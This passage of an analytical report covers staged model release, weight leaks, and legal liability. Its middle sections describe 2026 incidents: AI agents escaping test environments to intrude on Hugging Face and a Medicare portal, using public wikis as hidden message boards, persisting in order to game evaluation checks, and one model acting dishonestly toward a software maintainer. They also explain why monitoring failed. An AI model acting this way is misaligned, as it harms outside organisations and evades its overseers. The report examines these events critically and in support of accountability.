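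### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error. This precaution would still have worked if the model had leaked early. Moonshot made the hosted model available on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

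The precaution had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Someone with a copy can also try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model on hacking material.

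Moonshot nevertheless met its own standard, because a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. But the standard depends on what other developers have released, so if one publishes a more dangerous model, all the others may match it.

Removing knowledge from a model should survive a leak better than training it to refuse. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into a simulated company network, according to the US standards agency NIST.

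Anthropic kept Mythos's full abilities and restricted who could use them, whereas Moonshot reduced its model's abilities and planned to give everyone the weights. If Mythos's weights leak, Anthropic loses its main protection. Moonshot doesn't face that risk, but its approach also gives defenders a less capable model. Moonshot says open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

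### Government testing before release

Outside testers can look for dangers before the first stage begins. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework is due by 1 August, according to the news site Forkast. This early access gives the model to very few people, none of whom work for the developer.

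A developer may need to withdraw a model even after testing it extensively. The US government, the UK institute and private firms spent thousands of hours over several weeks working with Anthropic to test the safeguards on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model was on general release by 9 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). On 12 June the government issued the order that led Anthropic to switch it off, apparently because somebody had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem minor and the order unjustified, but it could comply within hours because the model was hosted.

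Officials cannot have an open-weight model switched off in this way, so they have to test it beforehand if they want to influence the decision to release it. Yet the UK institute, as quoted in Import AI, said in July that it would compare Kimi K3 with closed models "once its weights are publicly released". The institute could use its results to warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, but not to stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.

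### Testing as if for public release

A developer that gives weights to 2,000 people is probably making a public release, even if it doesn't call it one. One proposal is therefore that a developer should do the same safety testing before sharing weights with many recipients as it would before publishing them. The testers would have to assume that users will remove the model's refusals and retrain it.

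The formula can help decide what counts as "many". Suppose the rule applies whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 10%. A developer can then give out about 1,050 copies before it has to test if *p* is 0.01%, 105 if *p* is 0.1%, and only 10 if *p* is 1%. Since nobody knows *p*, a regulator or an industry body would do better to set a fixed number of copies than to let each developer estimate how trustworthy its recipients are.

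An advantage of the rule is that nobody has to prove what the developer wanted. A company that hoped for a leak and one that never considered one would both have to test the model first. Under the 10% version, Meta would have had to test LLaMA if it gave the model to more than about a hundred researchers, whatever it expected them to do. The rule would not cover Mythos, because Anthropic gave its partners no weights. That is sensible, since Mythos would presumably have failed a test for public release, yet it helped its approved users find thousands of flaws.

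A developer whose model fails the test can still train a version without the dangerous knowledge, give most people hosted access, or share the weights with a handful of researchers under tight security. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because testers miss problems and the developer may not look hard for them in its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends using independent auditors during a staged release. If the weights are being released, the auditors would need to finish before the first large group of recipients gets a copy.

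Testing reduces the harm from a leak but not the chance of one. A developer can reduce that chance by giving each recipient a differently marked copy, as Mistral may have done with Miqu, though recipients who compare their copies might find the marks. Even if marking halved *p* from 0.1% to 0.05%, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 2,000 recipients leaked the model. Marks also help investigators, who have reason to look inside the company if the leaked copy bears no recipient's mark.

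Cutting the number of recipients from 2,000 to 40 would do far more. The limit should cover everyone who can copy the file, including system administrators and contractors.

The developer could also publish, before the first stage, a plan for what it will do if the model leaks. The plan might cover whom the company will warn and how quickly, whether it will ask websites to remove copies, and whether it will let outsiders examine its access logs. OpenAI partly did this in 2019 when it said it would have to alert the people affected if it found GPT-2 being misused, though it had not decided how. A published plan makes a company's behaviour easier to judge. Meta sent takedown notices and Mistral did not, and outsiders could only guess at the reasons. If each company had published a plan beforehand, a departure from it would have given outsiders some evidence of its reasons.

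### Objections to staged and restricted release

Much of the burden of stricter limits would fall on academic researchers. Hosted access restricts what they can study, as Solaiman points out, while a downloaded model allows more thorough work. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-2 took long negotiations and let the company block a partner's publication on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues worried about researchers who could not afford to train large models themselves. They suggested vetting people once for access to several models, as some geneticists do for genomic data.

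The testing rule should restrict researchers less than a cap on recipients would. The developer does the testing and, once a model passes, can share it with 20,000 people or publish it. Researchers lose most when a model fails, because dangerous models are often the ones that safety researchers most want to examine. Letting a few of them work with the weights on machines the developer controls would meet part of this need, though it would favour those with good connections.

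Restricted access also lets the developer decide who benefits. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos to protect themselves, and most of its named partners were very large companies. In its headline about the unauthorised access, Tech Brew (2026) said that the group had got Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic later added organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, but it still decided which ones got access.

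*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to pick the early recipients. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Project Glasswing. A board could make the selection fairer, but it would not reduce the risk of a leak, and would increase it if it admitted more recipients in order to be fair.

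Some critics regard staged release as publicity, because a model that is supposedly too dangerous to publish sounds impressive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had itself withheld GPT-2 on similar grounds. There was also real evidence of what Mythos could do, since Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws.

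A company that wants publicity can still have good reasons to wait, but the publicity can also do harm. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted much of the early talk about misusing GPT-2. A developer could answer the critics by announcing, before the first stage, which findings would make it delay or cancel the next. Outsiders could then check whether it had looked for those problems and how it responded to any it found.

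## When a model acts outside its test environment

A staged release controls who can use a model, but not what the model does. In 2026 several developers found that models running on their own servers had got into other organisations' computer systems. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.

### Whether "release" is the right word

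Three questions separate these incidents from leaks and unauthorised access. The table gives the answers as far as anyone has reported them.

| Incident | Did a copy leave? | Did outsiders gain use of the model? | Did its effects reach others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its users |
| Unauthorised access to Mythos, April 2026 | No | Yes | None reported |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
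| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | No | Only the approved tester | Yes |

Releasing a model means making it available, so the last three incidents were not releases. The difference matters because the holder can still switch off a model it has not released. OpenAI did this with the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

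The three grades of deniable release do not strictly apply here either, but an investigator can still ask whether anyone in charge planned, tolerated or carelessly allowed the outcome. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted any of these intrusions.

### OpenAI's research model and Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems and that the company had told the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company did not yet know whose model was responsible.

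The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. It informed the public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) first called the event a "security incident during model evaluation". It said it ran such tests in "a highly isolated environment" and that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote of "a significant security incident". Fortune (2026) reported that, within days, AI executives were publicly demanding more detail.

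The account then changed. On 28 July OpenAI said that the "pre-release" model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the conduct as misaligned, meaning the models had pursued their tasks in ways the company did not want. It called the incident a "warning shot" and referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

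The August account also contained admissions missing from the first. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

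OpenAI published its first account a day after the discovery, so some errors were to be expected, and it later corrected the account. But that first account made the intrusion look like a single surprise, when staff had seen two clear warnings.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of their review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. Information about the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

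### Incidents that OpenAI did not announce

In September two outside researchers showed that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board in May, making about 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known but said nothing, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. The wiki's moderators had started deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers inferred that its staff had found the agents and shut them down.

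Researchers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Satter and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept quiet.

OpenAI did tell others that it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, and had disclosed it the day after making the connection. It regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, a problem it had already described in general terms. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was working on one.

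This defence has some merit. Editing a public wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company, and a developer that announced every odd thing its agents did would make the important cases harder to notice. However, the wiki's moderators had to clean up the pages without knowing where the edits came from. OpenAI could have told them privately with little effort and without an industry standard.

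The classification also became harder to defend once OpenAI decided that misalignment had caused the Hugging Face intrusion too. If companies announce security incidents but not misalignment, the public hears less about an event the more it looks like the model's own doing.

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The company started with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. It also coined the term "agent spam" for unwanted posts on other people's sites. In 53 cases, it found that agents had put images supplied by users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted addresses, so private data had left OpenAI's control even though the model weights had not. OpenAI was still reviewing older activity month by month,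 and said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

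Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

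The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently didn't know what had happened for about the first 54 days, which is a failure of monitoring. For the other 29, it knew but had not told the victim.

OpenAI's email opened by describing a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had "identified", as if it were helpfully reporting a flaw in someone else's server. It then said that the model had read internal files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and called it unacceptable. His office later wrote of "a rogue AI agent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI apologised and said, "We should have handled our response better."

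The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it found the company constructive afterwards. It also criticised the government's procedures, which suited attacks by malicious people but were poorly suited to recognising something new.

### When somebody else runs the test

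Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer doesn't run the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off. The institute reported in October that the model had targeted a real software project and its maintainer, and that no harm resulted. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

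Anthropic had trained the model and the institute was running the test, so each could truthfully say that the other controlled something essential. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. A clearer warning would apparently not have helped, which counts against blaming the institute's instructions alone. But the model could not have reached the project without internet access, however Anthropic had trained it.

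The institute also found unauthorised activity by OpenAI models in its tests. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI about an incident in its evaluations. In both cases the tester was better placed than the developer to notice the problem. A contract for such tests should therefore specify who can stop a run and who must warn the people affected.

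### "The model did it"

An organisation that wants to deny responsibility usually needs another person to blame, such as a rogue employee, but after an agent incident it can blame the model. Much of the press did this for the developers. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) said that the model "went rogue" and hacked the company "on its own".

"The model did it" can mean that no person ordered the act, or that no person is responsible for it. The first claim is well supported in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the intrusion, and Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that it had no malicious intent. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and OpenAI did not make it. In its August account, OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed several of its own failings.

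The phrase can still work as a denial when other people use it. In the delegation experiments, observers mostly blamed whoever made the final choice. A model can't pay compensation or answer questions in parliament, so if the public blames only the model, nobody has to answer for the harm.

There is a case that OpenAI could not have foreseen the conduct. It had tested the environment and had not given the agents direct internet access, and they got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Their persistence was also strange. Many kept working on Hugging Face's systems because they expected the test to check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. The agents also did not all behave alike, as some wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in.

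The case against OpenAI rests on what it chose:

- **Training.** Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed.
- **Tasks.** None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.
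- **Safeguards.** In an evaluation that OpenAI designed afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to. This does not excuse the lack of monitoring, since a model's reasoning can be monitored without changing how it performs. One agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", but nobody was reading what it wrote. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because it is for the monitoring system OpenAI was using in late August, after it had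 studied the incident.

The developer decides what tools, access, time and safeguards a model has, and an expert quoted by Scimex rightly noted that the same system may behave very differently when these change. TechRadar's argument that such models are not rogue at all and are "doing exactly what they are designed to do" goes too far, since OpenAI did not design them to attack Hugging Face.

A developer can also know that an act of this kind is likely without predicting a particular one. If only one run in ten million ended with an agent breaking into an outside system, a billion runs would produce about 100 break-ins. The rate is invented, but the number of runs is realistic, since OpenAI had billions to search. For the same reason, a leak was likely among the 2,000 approved researchers.

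On this evidence, OpenAI did not foresee the particular intrusion, but by 27 June it had good reason to expect more unauthorised activity. Its conduct is best described as careless. Some staff tolerated the behaviour by letting the test continue, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp its significance. This resembles the executive form of plausible deniability. The claim may well be true, but if so, a warning from one team did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

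The Medicare case is less favourable to OpenAI in one respect, because its researchers had sent the agent onto the internet, without the safeguards that its public models have, so the agent did not have to escape. In late September the Australian government wanted criminal charges if possible but had not worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and possibly nobody at OpenAI knew anything until August. The government is now considering several options, including an offence of failing to prevent such an act, which would avoid this difficulty.

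### The EU's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents.

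For OpenAI, the exemption is most useful for the internal prototype. The company's statement that it never intended to release that model may have reassured the public, and it also supports the argument that the Act does not apply. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, because some developers would test less if testing a model for dangerous abilities made them fully subject to the law.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is the main difficulty for the companies. Lawyers can dispute whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the model escapes. The Act defines real-world testing partly by its purpose, gathering data outside a laboratory, which suggests a planned trial. On that reading, an escape would not count. That argument is harder to make when researchers deliberately sent the agent onto the internet, as in the Medicare case.

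Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI faces a simpler problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had announced restricted early access in late June, so the model may already have been on the market when its agents took part in the July intrusion.

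A broad research exemption from the AI Act would leave a large gap, because developers often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards than their customers get. It would also give companies a reason to call a model a research prototype for as long as possible. However broad the exemption is, researchers still have to obey other EU law.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's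 executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Those subjects also apply to models that both companies already sell, so the Commission may be able to pursue part of the case without settling the dispute over research.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

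## Who answers for harm after a model gets out

Regulators can fine a company, but a fine does not compensate the person harmed by a leaked model. To get compensation, that person must find someone who is legally responsible and can afford to pay. This is hard when many people have handled the model.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone together, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to judge each official personally, by what they caused and whether they acted willingly.

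The blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and shields the technological system from it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

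After a leak, the nearest human is usually the leaker, who only partly fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. Elish was concerned with operators who had little control over the machine, whereas a leaker chooses to post the file. The idea better fits a junior employee, such as one who approved the leaker's application by following the company's own lax rules. A company can also arrange in advance for others to take the blame, through contracts like OpenAI's for GPT-2, which left most of the liability with its partners.

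In the earlier example, a company gave a model's weights to 2,000 approved researchers. Suppose one of them posts the file. A criminal downloads it, trains away the model's refusals and uses it to write malicious software. The software takes €5,000 from a retired teacher's bank account and wipes the only copies of some family photographs.

| Who | What they did | Why the teacher may get nothing from them |
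|---|---|---|
| Holder | Made the model and gave out 2,000 copies | It can say that other people did everything wrongful |
| Recipient | Accepted a copy under a licence | They may have guarded it well and lost it to a thief |
| Leaker | Posted the file | They may be anonymous or unable to pay |
| Host | Stored the file for others to download | The law often protects hosts that do not know a file is illegal, and a torrent has no single host |
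| Harmful user | Wrote and used the malicious software | They are probably in hiding, perhaps abroad |

In this example, the researcher is both the recipient and the leaker. By Thompson's criteria, the criminal caused the loss and meant to. The researcher willingly posted the file but may not have meant any harm. The company willingly gave out enough copies to make a leak likely, whether or not it wanted one. All three can bear some moral responsibility, but the teacher needs a legal claim, and only the company is easy to find and rich enough to be worth suing.

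### Negligence and other people's crimes

Negligence is the usual claim against somebody who caused harm through carelessness. In English law, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. American law is broadly similar.

The duty of care is the first obstacle, because English courts do not usually make one person responsible for stopping another from harming a stranger. One exception is when the defendant gave the wrongdoer something dangerous. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), a police officer left his post, went to a bar and fired a service revolver in a jealous rage, injuring a bystander. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British territories, held the government liable in negligence because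 the police had given him access to the gun despite warning signs.

A company that gave a dangerous model to an applicant it had reason to distrust would be in a similar position. The comparison is weaker if the company knew nothing bad about the researcher. It is also weaker because a bullet injures people directly, while the weights harmed the teacher only after a second wrongdoer found and used them.

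To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, a court compares the precautions it took with those it could reasonably have taken. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

By the earlier calculation, giving copies to only 40 researchers and hosted access to the rest would lower the chance of a leak from 86% to 4%. If a leak would do €10 million of harm, this change would prevent €8.2 million of harm on average. A careful company would make the change even if extra servers and lost research cost €3 million. But if the public could download an equally capable model anyway, the leak might add only €1 million of harm. The change would then prevent €820,000 of harm on average, less than its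 cost, and the company could reasonably refuse to make it.

Causation is harder to prove. The teacher must show that the criminal used this model and would not have done the same damage with another one. The teacher must also show that better precautions would probably have prevented the leak, meaning a chance of more than 50%. Reducing the number of copies from 2,000 to 40 would have prevented about 95% of leaks, which easily meets that standard. Marking each copy would have prevented only about 27%, since it lowered the chance of a leak from 86% to 63% in the earlier example. A teacher whose only complaint was the lack of marks would therefore lose, even if marking was so cheap that any careful company would have done it.

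A company can also argue that it isn't responsible for the harm because somebody else's crime broke the chain of causation. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, because nobody had told it about earlier fires lit by intruders and it had no reason to expect one.

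The researcher's decision to post the file is unlikely to break the chain of causation, because the company's precautions should have guarded against exactly that. The criminal's conduct is more likely to break it, depending largely on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of crime. If the company's own tests showed that the model was good at writing malicious software, the company can hardly argue that the crime was unforeseeable. Avoiding the tests would not necessarily help, since a court can ask what the company ought to have known, as the two senators did in their letter to Meta.

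The four explanations in the original hypothetical would therefore lead to different results:

- **Planned.** The company could hardly argue that the leaker broke a chain of events that it had arranged itself.
- **Tolerated.** The security staff's warning would be the teacher's best evidence of a breach.
- **Careless.** The teacher would need to identify a missing precaution that would probably have stopped the leak.
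- **Stolen from a well-defended university.** The claim would probably fail because the company had taken reasonable care.

Even with a strong case, the teacher might not recover the €5,000, because English courts seldom compensate purely financial losses in negligence claims. The teacher would have a better chance if the software had disabled a medical device and caused an injury.

### When an employee is the leaker

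Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. The leading British case on a leak by an employee is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020).

In November 2013 the supermarket chain Morrisons gave Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor, the payroll data of its whole workforce, about 126,000 people, to send to its outside auditors, KPMG. He sent it, but also secretly copied it to a USB stick. Two months later he posted the details of 98,998 employees on a public file-sharing site. Skelton had a grudge over a verbal warning, and he set up a false email account to frame a colleague who had been involved in the disciplinary proceedings. He received an eight-year prison sentence, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

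The trial judge found that Morrisons was not itself at fault but was liable for what Skelton did. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. It asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised work that it was fair to treat it as done in the ordinary course of his employment. Morrisons had given him the opportunity to leak, but the court held that opportunity alone was not enough. His reason for acting also mattered, and he had been "pursuing a personal vendetta", not trying to further his employer's business.

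An engineer who posted a model's weights out of spite would be in much the same position as Skelton. The same is probably true of an engineer who posted them in the belief that everybody should have the model, since that is also a private purpose, although the court did not consider that motive. The claim against the employer would be stronger if the engineer's job was to distribute the model and they posted the weights in a misguided attempt to win users for the company.

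*Morrisons* therefore gives a company more reason to blame a rogue employee. The company concedes that the file came from inside, but if the court believes the explanation, the company may owe nothing for what the employee did. If a manager had quietly asked the employee to post the file, the company would have authorised the act and would be liable, but the teacher would have to prove that this happened.

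An employer whose staff leak data could still be held liable after this decision if the facts were different. Morrisons had also argued that the Data Protection Act ruled out vicarious liability altogether, but the judges were not persuaded, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another skirmish on the boundaries of vicarious liability* (2020).

In the hypothetical, however, the leaker does not work for the company. Courts sometimes extend vicarious liability to relationships that closely resemble employment, but a university researcher who downloads a model for their own project has no such relationship with its developer. The teacher could try suing the university instead, but the university could also rely on *Morrisons*.

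### Making a hacked organisation prove its care

The claimants in *Morrisons* could not prove that the company itself was at fault. Under EU data protection law, the organisation has to prove that its security was adequate.

The European Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) concerned an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the agency's systems and published personal data, affecting more than 6 million people. One of them, VB, claimed about €510 because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was poor.

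On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the European court how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European court ruled that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inadequate, because the law requires organisations to reduce risks, and nobody can eliminate them. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. It also could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack, unless it proved that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, for example by showing that any failure on its part did not cause the damage.

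The court gave two reasons for putting the burden of proof on the organisation. Organisations will take more care if they know they may have to prove that they did, and the right to compensation would lose much of its value if ordinary people had to prove what was wrong with a computer system they had never seen. The judges also wanted national courts to examine the actual measures and their effects, not just how the organisation had intended to comply. An expert's report does not automatically settle whether the measures were adequate.

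The GDPR protects personal data, so it would apply to leaked weights only if they contained some, for instance because the model had memorised people's addresses. The teacher's losses didn't come from any such data. If the same burden applied to AI models, the company that lost its file through a well-defended university could produce its vetting records, its storage rules and its checks on the university, while the company that approved anyone with a working email address would have little to show. The company whose security staff had warned of a leak would have relevant records, but they would count against it.

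Reversing the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody recorded who downloaded the model or how the company vetted them, the teacher loses unless the burden is on the company.

### Product liability and leaked software

Product liability seems more promising for the teacher because it does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that people use through a remote server.

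EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). People usually cannot sue private companies under a directive until national law implements it, so victims in Austria may have to wait.

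The new rules do not cover products that reached the market before the deadline, so they do not help anyone harmed by the original LLaMA. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

The holder of a leaked model has an important defence under the Directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. According to the preamble, a manufacturer should not have to pay when someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will.

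Because the company has to prove this defence, a denial that nobody can disprove is not enough. The defence should fail if the company arranged the leak, since it then supplied the model through somebody else. It can succeed if the company was merely careless, because it depends on who released the model, not on how well the company guarded it. The outcome is less clear if the company tolerated the leak. It did not put the model on the market itself, but it can hardly say that the model got out against its will.

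In the hypothetical, though, the teacher can argue that the company had already placed the model on the market when it gave out the 2,000 copies. Under the Directive, placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The company would reply that helping researchers is not commercial. But a free supply can have a business purpose, and a developer that hopes researchers will build on its model arguably has one. If the teacher wins this argument, who posted the file makes no difference to the defence. A company that lost its weights to a thief before giving anyone a copy would have a much stronger defence.

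The teacher must also show that the model was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The teacher could argue that its refusals should have been harder to remove. If a court agreed, the crime would not reduce what the company owed, because the Directive rules out a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage. The company's better argument would be that the model was safe when it left the company and became dangerous only when the criminal retrained it.

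A leak can narrow a company's liability. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that can still update a product remains in control of it, and is liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A company can update a model it hosts but not leaked copies, so it can argue that those copies are outside its control.

If the teacher overcame all these obstacles, the wiped photographs would count as damage, because the Directive covers the destruction of data not used for work. The stolen €5,000 probably would not, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

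### Open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Its preamble describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on. A volunteer can therefore publish a program on a public site without becoming liable as a manufacturer. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or if it takes users' personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

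A leak does not make a model open-source software, because the person who posts it has no right to license it. An official open-weight release has a better claim to the Directive's open-source exemption. However, the Directive refers to source code and does not mention weights, so a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights alone is enough. It would also have to decide whether a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other products is acting commercially.

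A business that sells a product containing free software is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Someone who substantially changes a model outside the original developer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the new version. This helps a victim if a company sells an altered copy of a leaked model, but not the teacher, because an anonymous person who posts a file for fun is not running a business.

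### The argument for reversing the burden of proof

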